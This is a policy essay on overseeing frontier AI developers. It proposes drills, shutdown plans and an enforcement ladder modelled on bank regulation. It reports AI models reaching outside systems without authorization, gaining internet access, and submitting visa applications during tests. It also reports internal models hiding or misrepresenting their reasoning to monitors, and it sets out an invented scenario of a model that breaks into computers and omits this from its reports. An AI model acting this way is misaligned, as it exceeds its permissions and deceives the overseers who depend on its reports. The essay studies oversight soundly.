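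Central banks had more freedom. The Federal Reserve doesn't depend on fees that a bank could withdraw or on yearly funding from Congress, and in 2009 it could draw on hundreds of trained supervisors. But its independence has limits. Feldberg points out that the number of banks tested shrank considerably after 2018, when political pressure for lighter regulation was strong. Few governments have an agency with comparable independence and expertise in AI, and building one would take years.

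Many countries adopted stress tests after 2009 without any agreement between them, and they do not seem to have competed to offer the easiest test. This is mildly encouraging for a government that fears driving AI developers abroad. But a bank that passes a credible test can borrow more cheaply, so banks and their governments had something to gain from credible tests. AI developers would have a similar reason to accept tests only if customers, insurers or investors rewarded them for passing.

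Regulators also introduced the tests during a crisis, when banks needed public money and could hardly refuse. A government that wanted to test AI developers before a disaster would have less leverage, and might have to start with voluntary tests with no penalty for poor results.

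## A test of whether a developer can correct its models under commercial pressure

A voluntary test could examine the company rather than its models. Outside evaluators already study what models can do and how they behave, but they know much less about whether a company could notice a serious fault in a model its customers were using, decide to act, and correct it while losing money or falling behind a rival. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

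No regulator appears to run such a test. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise in which AI companies talked through an attack on an AI system, but it focused on sharing information, not on withdrawing a profitable model. The written terms of the accord that leaders of six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 come closer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have an internal team check that staff fix the problems they find, an outside auditor assess the controls, and a board committee oversee both. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor could confirm that a shutdown procedure exists without seeing anyone use it.

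### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice taken a version of GPT-4o, for a long time the default model in ChatGPT, away from its users. The first time, in April 2025, an update had made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
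| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have the old version back, with paid users to follow |

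The last row comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces. The episode lasted about five days, and the technical work of restoring the old model took one day.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, people in a small trial liked the update, and none of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the favorable results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a launch over concerns like those of its testers, even when other results are favorable. A test that measured a developer's correction time from the day of release would miss the time OpenAI lost by setting those concerns aside.

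Commercial pressure was probably light in this case. The previous version was ready to use, so customers always had a working product, and many of them had complained about the new one.

The second withdrawal was more expensive. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by August 12 all paid users had it again (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Some customers had been canceling their subscriptions, according to Ticong (2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model's warmth. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each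 day.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, but customers would probably have objected just as quickly to a withdrawal for safety reasons. Shortly before, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people angriest about losing such a model may include some of those it is harming. A realistic test would have to continue for several days after the developer withdraws a model, because the developer may restore it when subscribers complain.

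Neither withdrawal was complete, because other businesses could still build products on GPT-4o throughout both episodes using OpenAI's API, the service that connects their software to the company's models.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

A company can also promise in advance to stop, as Anthropic did in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

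Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. The second reason was that the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Meeting one security standard, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

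The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious and follows from the same logic as the race between two developers described earlier. Any company under commercial pressure would also find it convenient, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

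Anthropic still commits to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained catastrophic risk, until it matches them. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress. A pause does a company the least harm when it has a comfortable lead, and less harm than usual when its rivals are similarly held back. Anthropic doesn't commit to delay in a close race against careless rivals, although it says it would strongly consider pausing then too. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

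Many outsiders consider this a broken promise, and some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy did lead Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, so that conclusion goes too far. But the company could rewrite the commitment before it ever had to make an expensive pause, so the policy never provided much evidence of how Anthropic would act under pressure.

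### Staff fears and a six-week delay

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

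OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Neither anonymous employees nor a spokesperson can prove what a company's executives would do in a crisis.

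Six days later, Anthropic announced a larger delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Amodei's essay mentions separate measures, including a limit on staff use of one model and a pause in general releases until the company's misuse filters improved. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

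Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is mild evidence that investors will tolerate caution. But Anthropic chose the timing, was not responding to an incident, and was holding back models that were not yet generating revenue. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for would be harder.

### An illustrative scenario

This invented scenario uses the developer from the earlier example, which is worth $100 billion and earns $20 billion a year from one model. Its other products bring in another $5 billion. Its shares have fallen by a quarter in two months, as an index of US chip stocks did in October and November 2026, so it would struggle to raise new money.

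The fault is that when the model works alone on long tasks, it sometimes uses passwords it finds to enter other companies' computers and leaves this out of its reports. This is plausible, since Mascellino notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without authorization during testing.

| Time | What the organizers do | What the company has to do |
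|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Add altered records of the model's work to the company's monitoring system | Notice them |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. at the latest | Point out the records, if nobody has found them | Work out whether the fault is real and how common it is |
| Three hours later | Announce that a rival has launched a better model and that two large customers may switch | Choose between closer monitoring, blocking the model's access to outside networks, returning to an older model, and full withdrawal |
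| Six hours later | Report that the company's shares have dropped another 8% | Decide, and record who made the decision |
| After the decision | Reveal that a reseller is not answering and that a group of hospitals depends on the model | Carry out the correction and find every copy |
| The next day | Send in cancellations and a proposal from the head of sales to restore the model | Hold firm, or show evidence that the fault is gone |

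The organizers would answer technical questions during the exercise, but their answers would be imperfect. They might tell the engineers that the fault seems to occur in about one task in 100,000, with a real chance that the true rate is ten times higher or lower. Companies have to make real corrections on evidence this uncertain, and Anthropic's experience with its biological tests suggests that reaching certainty can take longer than building the next model.

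Some versions of the scenario should contain a false alarm. Otherwise a company could pass every time by withdrawing the model at the first sign of trouble, which would teach its staff very little. Needless withdrawals also hurt people, even when the company acts in good faith. For example, a hospital could lose its scheduling assistant for a week. The right response to a minor fault might be to block one feature, and a company that does this should get credit for it.

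### What to measure

OpenAI's April 2025 rollback shows how an assessor might fill in most of the scorecard:

| Measure | How to record it | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to detect | From the first warning until staff recognize the fault | About two days after full release, though some testers had doubts before launch |
| Hours to decide | From recognition until someone orders a correction | Less than a day |
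| Hours to restrict | From the order until the first limit takes effect, then until the correction is complete | The first limit the same night, the full rollback by about Tuesday |
| Share of copies reached | Copies corrected, divided by all copies in use | Free users first, paid users later |
| Fallback | Whether an older model can take over | Yes, the previous version |
| Revenue lost | Compared with an ordinary week | OpenAI gave no figure |
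| Months the company could bear it | Cash divided by the monthly shortfall | Probably not a concern |
| Authority | Who may overrule the person responsible for safety | OpenAI launched the update despite some testers' doubts |

The share of copies that a restriction reaches can matter more than how quickly the developer imposes it. Suppose the invented developer's model carries out 10 million tasks a day, and one in 100,000 leads to a break-in, or 100 a day. If the company takes 30 hours to detect the fault, 20 to decide what to do and 6 to restrict the model, about 233 break-ins happen in those 56 hours. Suppose the restriction then covers only 90% of use, because some customers run the model through resellers or on their own machines. The other 10% leads to 10 break-ins a day, or 420 over the six weeks that a permanent fix takes.

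Halving the time to decide would prevent about 42 break-ins, while raising the share from 90% to 95% would prevent 210. A developer therefore needs an up-to-date list of everywhere its model runs, including customized versions and the copies its own engineers use. If customers have the model on their own machines and can ignore a request to delete it, the developer may never reach 100%, and the test should record this as a limit the developer accepted when it released the model that way.

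A company can switch to an older model only if it has kept the model ready, has enough chips to run it and has checked that the model doesn't have the same fault. If the hypothetical developer's older model brought in 60% of the usual revenue, six weeks without the newer one would cost about $0.9 billion instead of $2.3 billion.

How long the company could last depends on its cash:

months = cash ÷ (monthly spending − remaining monthly revenue)

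Suppose it has $12 billion and spends $2.5 billion a month.

| | Remaining revenue per month | Shortfall per month | Months until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays in use | $2.08 billion | $0.42 billion | 29 |
| An older model takes over | $1.42 billion | $1.08 billion | 11 |
| Nothing replaces it | $0.42 billion | $2.08 billion | 6 |

This developer could easily survive a six-week withdrawal. If its managers said during the test that they couldn't afford one, the assessor would know that they were unwilling rather than unable to pay for it. The calculation is optimistic, because some customers would leave for good and lenders might demand early repayment, so a company should also run it with worse figures. A smaller developer with two months of cash might really be unable to pay for the correction, and a larger reserve would help.

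Authority is harder to quantify. Anthropic's policy makes a designated officer responsible for approving model development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments. A test could show what happens when that officer wants to restrict a model late at night and the chief executive disagrees. The assessor would record whether anyone overruled the officer, on what grounds, and whether the board heard about it.

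A developer could speed up the decision by letting its safety lead restrict a model for a few hours without permission. At the invented developer, six hours offline would cost at most about $14 million, which is small compared with the harm in question, and would give executives time to study the evidence. This power might also make staff more willing to report doubts, since acting on them would no longer require arguing with the whole company. But executives might reverse every restriction once the six hours were up, so the test should also count reversals.

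### Tabletop, drill and live rollback

A regulator could run the scenario in three ways. The costs below are rough estimates for the invented developer. They assume that a day of one employee's time costs $4,000 and that customers moved to the older model pay 40% less.

| | Tabletop exercise | Unannounced drill | Live rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Twenty managers and engineers talk through the scenario for a day | A hundred staff respond to planted evidence for two days and correct a test copy of the system | The company moves 5% of customers' work to an older model for a day |
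| Cost | $80,000 | $800,000 | $1.1 million in revenue, plus staff time |
| Strongest evidence it gives | People know the plan and agree on who decides | People notice the fault and act without preparation | The correction works on real systems |
| Main gap | Nobody has to do anything | The test copy may be simpler than the real system | Everyone knows when it will end |

The tabletop exercise is cheap enough to repeat every few months, and would quickly reveal whether three executives each believed that one of the others could order a shutdown. But participants only say what they would do, and people describe their own behavior generously. Surprise can also matter a lot, even for pilots, who practice emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots the same emergencies in two forms. The pilots responded well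 and consistently when an emergency arrived in the way they had practiced, but their responses varied widely when it came unexpectedly. A developer that does well in a scheduled exercise may likewise do much worse when a problem arises without warning.

Financial regulators have a way to test a company by surprise without endangering it. EU law requires important financial firms to undergo simulated cyberattacks at least every three years. The testers attack the firm's live systems, and only a small group at the firm knows about the test in advance. That group can stop the exercise if it starts to cause damage. An AI drill would need a similar group, partly to keep staff from reporting the invented break-ins to the police.

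Only a live rollback shows that the correction itself works. On August 1, 2012, after a software update went wrong, computers at the trading company Knight Capital began sending millions of unwanted orders. The company had installed the new software on only seven of its eight servers. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed it from those seven, which spread the fault to all eight. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An AI developer that returned to an older model could make a similar mistake if, for example, newer safety filters did not work with that model.

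Live rollbacks are risky for customers, so a company should start with a small share of traffic and leave out hospitals and other critical users until it has practiced elsewhere. Moving all of the hypothetical developer's customers for a day would cost up to $22 million in revenue. That seems hard to justify every year, but it might be reasonable once, before the company first sells a model that can act alone for days.

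Mehta proposes exercises in which one team creates trouble and another responds. The scenarios include an employee who tries to steal an internal AI agent, someone who tampers with a model's training, and a sudden jump in capability at several developers. The organizers would measure how quickly officials sorted the reports, how widely companies adopted a fix, how long an intruder went unnoticed and how good the companies' disclosures were. They would use the results to revise the response plans and the safety requirements. Mehta would also compare these responses with what companies do now, which could show whether the scheme improves anything.

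None of Mehta's scenarios requires a company to choose between safety and revenue, but adding a rival's launch and a falling share price would take almost no effort. Mehta's exercises do have the advantage of involving several developers at once, which could reveal dependencies they share. Two companies may use the same cloud provider or software tool, and each may be counting on the same spare chips to run its older model.

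The cheapest sensible program would probably combine a tabletop exercise every quarter, one surprise drill a year, and a small live rollback whenever the company changes the systems that deliver its models to customers.

### Living wills and shutdown plans

A drill works better if the company already has a written plan. Since the 2008 crisis, US law has required large banks to write "living wills", which explain how they could close in an orderly way without a public rescue. Mehta suggests an AI equivalent, a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and hopes that writing one would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta also argues that Anthropic's change of policy has made such plans more necessary, since the old commitment to pause served part of the same purpose.

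A shutdown plan would list every place where the model runs, the people who can restrict it, and the older model that would replace it, including how many chips that model needs. It would also identify customers who could be harmed without a substitute. While preparing the plan, the company would check that its contracts allow it to withdraw a model at once. The plan would also set out what evidence the company needs before it restores the model, because the hardest arguments may come a week after the shutdown, when the fault seems to have gone and customers are leaving.

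The plan should explain on a separate page how the developer's own engineers would work without the faulty model. If they use it to write and check software, they may need it to carry out the rollback. They should practice working without it in a drill.

The record of bank living wills suggests that regulators have to read the plans closely, because otherwise a plan can easily become a long document that nobody expects to use. In April 2016, US regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, several years after the banks started writing them. Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, and regulators restricted some of its expansion until it produced a better one in 2017.

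Even a good plan may go unused. Swiss authorities had prepared to wind down Credit Suisse, but they arranged its sale to UBS instead, partly because they feared that using the plan would spread the panic. A government might hesitate in the same way before letting an AI developer withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on. Small live rollbacks would make the plan more believable, since officials and customers would have seen part of it work. Such practice is easier for AI developers than for banks, which cannot rehearse a closure on 5% of their depositors.

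### Rehearsed answers and missing temptation

Companies will prepare for any test that matters to them, and some will cheat. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen the plans for a mock attack beforehand. Officials had become suspicious because the guards performed better than computer simulations had predicted. Organizers could make cheating harder by varying the fault, the date and the pressure, and by keeping a large collection of scenarios that only they could see.

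Some rehearsal is welcome, however. A company that has practiced until it can restrict a model within an hour in twenty different scenarios has probably become better at restricting models. Preparation is therefore less of a problem here than in a bank stress test, where a short-term hedge can improve the result but little else. Preparation is harmful when it helps only with the test, as when a company keeps an older model ready only during the month when the drill usually happens.

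Temptation is harder to reproduce. Everyone in a drill eventually knows that the rival's launch is invented and that the company will keep its customers, so an executive loses nothing by choosing safety. British researchers studying aircraft evacuation had a similar problem, because volunteers in ordinary trials left calmly. In the late 1980s Helen Muir and colleagues at Cranfield offered a £5 bonus to the first half of the volunteers to get out, and people pushed, climbed over seats and jammed the narrow gaps. The bonus could not reproduce the fear of fire, but it revealed problems that the calm trials had hidden.

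A regulator could also put real money at stake. The 5% rollback costs the company revenue, and it would cost more during the week of a product launch. If the company had to extend the rollback until it met a stated safety standard, the total cost would be uncertain, which is closer to a real correction. No regulator would want to risk billions of dollars on an exercise, so the stakes would always be much lower than in a crisis.

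Drills therefore give better evidence of failure than of success. A company that cannot find all the copies of its model when nothing is at stake will not find them during a price war. A company that does everything right in a drill has shown that it can act, but not that it is willing to when revenue is at stake. The best evidence of willingness comes from real decisions. An assessor could review every launch the company delayed, every model it restricted and every warning it set aside during the past year, with the dates and the revenue at stake. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is valuable because it describes a real decision, and a regulator could require a similar account after each serious correction. Such records will be sparse at first, and companies will word them carefully, but they describe choices people made with real money at stake.

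### Models that recognize the test

The test evaluates the company, but the model may take part in it. Developers use AI to monitor AI, and the model that sorts the planted records might recognize them as artificial and treat them differently. The engineers might also use the faulty model to help investigate its own fault. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given them a misleading version of it.

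The scenario avoids the worst of this problem because the organizers plant records of a fault and watch what people do, so the model does not have to misbehave on cue. They could make the records more convincing by altering ones from real incidents. They should also keep their messages about the drill out of any system the model can read, and have a different model or a human team check the results. A separate part of the exercise could switch off the company's AI assistants and measure how much longer the staff take.

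These precautions would not show whether the company could detect a model that was deliberately hiding a fault. Testing that requires a different experiment, in which researchers train a model to conceal something and ask another team to find it. If a company did badly at this, its quick response times in the drill would be much less reassuring, because they would leave out the time a fault went undetected.

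### Secrecy and misuse by the regulator

Attackers might learn from a full report on a drill that the company takes two days to notice a certain kind of fault, or that one reseller does not answer the phone at weekends. But if the company kept everything secret, customers and insurers could not tell a good result from a bad one, and the company would have less reason to improve.

The regulator could publish the main times and the share of copies reached, and withhold the details until the company had fixed the weaknesses. It could treat those details much as Anthropic's policy treats material deleted from the public reports on its own models' risks. At least 200 employees see the complete version. When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewers see nearly everything and say publicly whether they agree with the reasons for the deletions and whether the missing material affects their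 disagreements with the company. A similar reviewer could read the whole drill report and tell the public if the summary was misleading.

A government might also abuse the test. Officials who ran it would learn where a company's models operate, who can switch them off and how quickly. They could use that knowledge to threaten a developer that had offended them, or to cut off a model that a political opponent relied on. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reporting to watch companies' capabilities, force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their models or punish those that fell out of favor. Making the program voluntary offers only limited protection, because a more hostile government could inherit it.

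Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data, penalties for breaking those limits, and a ban on collecting model weights or user data. Companies and civil society groups would sit on an oversight board, courts could review major decisions, and the program would end unless legislators periodically renewed it. Mehta accepts that these measures would reduce the danger but not remove it.

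The design of the test can also help. The company's own staff should carry out every correction, and the regulator should hold no passwords or switches. The power to run a drill should be separate from any power to order a real withdrawal, so that an official who wanted to shut down a model would have to persuade a court or another agency. The evaluators could keep the list of copies on the company's premises and give the regulator only the totals. A government willing to ignore the law could still send police to the data center, but it can already do that without a test.

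## Which companies would be covered and what a breach would trigger

A requirement for a safety share, a bond or a drill has no effect on companies it doesn't cover, and little effect if nobody checks compliance or if breaking the rule is cheaper than following it. Bank regulators have worked on these problems for decades, while AI has several proposals, a voluntary agreement and some scattered legal powers.

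### How regulators pick out the largest banks

Every year, international regulators score about 75 of the world's largest banks on five measures: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. A bank's score on each measure is its share of the group's total, and all five measures count equally. A bank with shares of 3%, 2%, 4%, 1% and 2% averages 2.4%. Any bank that averages 1.3% or more carries the capital surcharge, which for this bank would be 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can also add a bank that the formula misses.

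These measures estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do to others, while other rules address how likely it is to fail. A similar score for AI could reflect how many hospitals, businesses and public agencies depend on a developer's models. It would be a much worse measure of misuse risk, because a small company with few customers could still release a model that helped someone build a weapon. Like Mehta's relative scales for autonomy and reach, the score also wouldn't rise if every developer became more dangerous at once.

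### Choosing which AI companies to cover

Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, proposed in September 2026 to cover companies with more than 5% of US or global AI computing capacity. At most 19 companies could exceed 5% of either total, and the real number would be far smaller. Large data centers are also hard to hide. But somebody would have to decide whether a rented chip counts toward its owner's share or its user's. Anthropic rents much of its compute from cloud companies, so a rule that counted only owners might cover those companies but not Anthropic. Counting rented chips toward both shares seems better, since the developer decides what to train and the owner can switch off the chips.

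Mehta would leave more to judgment and have a government coordinator decide which developers are systemically important. That could cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model, but designation by judgment has a poor record in US finance. After the 2008 crisis, a council of regulators designated four large nonbank financial companies. The insurer MetLife sued and won in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three.

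In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would base coverage on research spending. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

They mainly object to model-based triggers, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many larger ones and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute is also getting harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute another model used to generate the training data. A trigger based on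 dangerous behavior would be even worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for such behavior.

Some risks extend beyond any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's monitoring systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models, one highly capable but lacking information about biological weapons and the other weak but with extensive information about them. Each might pose little danger unless someone used them together.

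Four invented companies show how the triggers differ:

| Company | Over 5% of AI compute | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | A model above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that owns 12% of capacity and trains no large models | Yes, if owners count | No | No |
| Developer that rents 6% of capacity and spends $15 billion on research | Yes, if users count | Yes | Yes |
| Developer with 1% of capacity and $2 billion of research, running many small models together | No | Yes | No |
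| Start-up that spends $200 million training a model on a stronger model's outputs | No | No | No |

The spending rule covers both large developers, and an accountant can check it. But the threshold would need regular increases to keep covering only the frontier. On Gan's figures, Anthropic spent roughly $4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on compute for uses other than serving paying customers, so it may now spend $1 billion on research in a month or two. The rule also doesn't cover the start-up. Only a test of what the start-up's model can do, or a decision like the one Mehta gives the coordinator, would cover it.

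A company-based trigger can work alongside the raw compute minimum for testing suggested earlier. Spending would determine which companies have to meet a safety share and take part in drills. Models would need a minimum amount of testing based on their training compute, whoever made them.

### Examiners who stay

Large banks deal with the same supervisors all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working only on each of the eight largest US banks. These supervisors read daily and weekly reports, can demand almost any document, and sit in on internal meetings. Some US examiners have desks inside the banks, but British regulators mostly don't, which suggests that access to information matters more than location. Examiners usually start by asking whether the bank manages its own risks well, and go through the underlying data themselves if the answers seem wrong.

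Peter Wills argued for supervising AI developers in this way in a 2025 paper. Supervisors could delay or reverse a model's release, or require changes to the model. They might read logs of its reasoning and try to repeat a surprising test result. They could examine the model on the company's premises to avoid creating a second copy that a spy could steal.

The case for continuous supervision is strongest when a company uses its newest model internally for months before release, because a check at release would come too late. Continuous supervision is also affordable while there are few companies to watch. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of ten developers would take 200 people, fewer than work on the euro area's bank stress tests. Recruiting 200 people who understand frontier models and will accept a government salary would be harder than funding the positions.

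Close supervision doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors found many of the problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

Supervisors also need some distance from politicians. CAISSI, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A developer might reasonably worry about who would see what those officials learned.

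### A watchdog that the industry pays for

The brokerage industry offers another precedent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by US brokers, polices them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed something similar for AI. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

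US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a related plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was partly a response to developers' complaints that the government kept intervening in their releases without consistent rules.

An industry-funded body could match AI companies' salaries, which a government agency usually can't. Mark's proposal, posted on a forum for effective altruists, would give every member company a board seat and add independent directors whom the supervising agency approves. Safety researchers on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules. Mark accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would at least be public.

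Three former officials and policy researchers are cautiously supportive in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, though a board's priorities can still drift toward the industry's. The three writers would use only money from neutral sources to define "safe", and spend the companies' money on shared testing equipment. Access is another problem, because companies now decide for each release what outsiders may see. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies.

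In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new regulation but wants independent testing. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. Such testing would suit faults that testers can reproduce. But a 30-day test before release, whoever ran it, would be little evidence of whether the company could withdraw the model six months later.

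The administration doesn't appear to have created the body. Congress is deadlocked, and by the end of September the United States had settled on self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A week earlier, Steele (2026) used the history of finance to argue in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulation could be part of AI oversight but never all of it.

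### The White House Accord

On September 29, six companies signed the voluntary Accord described earlier, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which own a great deal of AI compute, did not sign.

The text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies and a White House task force agreed on in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's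 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire one on December 31 and keep the promise without an audit taking place in 2027. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues for rules for auditors too, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. The argument is self-interested, since it comes from an auditor, but the history of credit ratings supports it. The Accord also sets no minimum for safety research, requires no money in advance and doesn't test whether a company can withdraw a model.

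President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other". Friedman's shared liability would give them a financial reason to do that, which the Accord does not provide. Under the Accord, a company that noticed a rival's poor controls might prefer to keep quiet about its own.

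Still, the Accord may be a first step. It includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force has gone a little further than the text. In October it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that an Anthropic model prompted the task force's first action by submitting visa applications during a test.

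### The ladder in banking

A US bank that runs short of capital faces consequences that regulators set out in advance. The main steps are:

| The bank's capital | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 7% of risk-weighted assets, or higher for many large banks | Limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses |
| Below 4.5% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Below 3% | Pressure to raise new capital or sell the bank, no bonuses for senior executives without approval, and possibly new managers |
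| 2% or less of total assets, on a slightly different measure | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Congress wrote the lower steps into law in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis. During the 1980s, regulators had let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, but many took larger risks. Regulators were tempted to delay because closing a lender would have caused an immediate outcry, while the cost of leaving it open would fall on someone else later. In 1987, five senators met regulators on behalf of Lincoln Savings, whose owner had donated to their campaigns. Regulators did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost the government about $3 billion.

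Officials can cite fixed rules when a senator pressures them. Fixed rules also let a bank's managers know what will happen at the next step, which gives them a reason to raise money before the bank reaches it.

The automatic steps work only if the capital ratio falls early enough before a bank fails, and often it doesn't. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the 1991 law had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis, partly because capital declines late. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized almost until the day it closed. Automatic steps for AI companies would be less reliable, because AI has no measure as good as a bank's capital ratio.

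### A ladder for AI developers

An AI ladder should therefore start from events that an outsider can confirm, such as a missed report or a failed drill, and leave risk scores out of it. One version might look like this, with illustrative time limits:

| Trigger | Automatic step | Could a government order it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A late report, or a safety share below the minimum for one quarter | Weekly reports and an extra audit | In the EU, partly. In the US, mostly by agreement |
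| A second breach, or a failed drill that the company cannot pass within 60 days | No new models, users or tools, including inside the company | In the EU, for models on the market. In the US, indirectly |
| A serious incident that the company concealed, or a known fault still uncorrected after 30 days | No training of more capable models | Probably not without a new law |
| Any further breach | Withdrawal of the model under supervision | In the EU, yes. In the US, only by stretching other powers |

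The second step has to cover internal use. If it stopped only public releases, the company could still use its newest model for its own research, where fewer people would see what it did. The third step should be easier for officials to impose than a withdrawal, because customers would keep the products they already have and training can restart. Lorica recounts that OpenAI paused some of its own training in September after an internal model found a gap in its network and gained limited access to the internet.

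Officials would still need some discretion, because a flood, for example, could delay a company's report. They could be allowed to waive a step only if they publish their reasons within a few days, so that they have to justify not acting.

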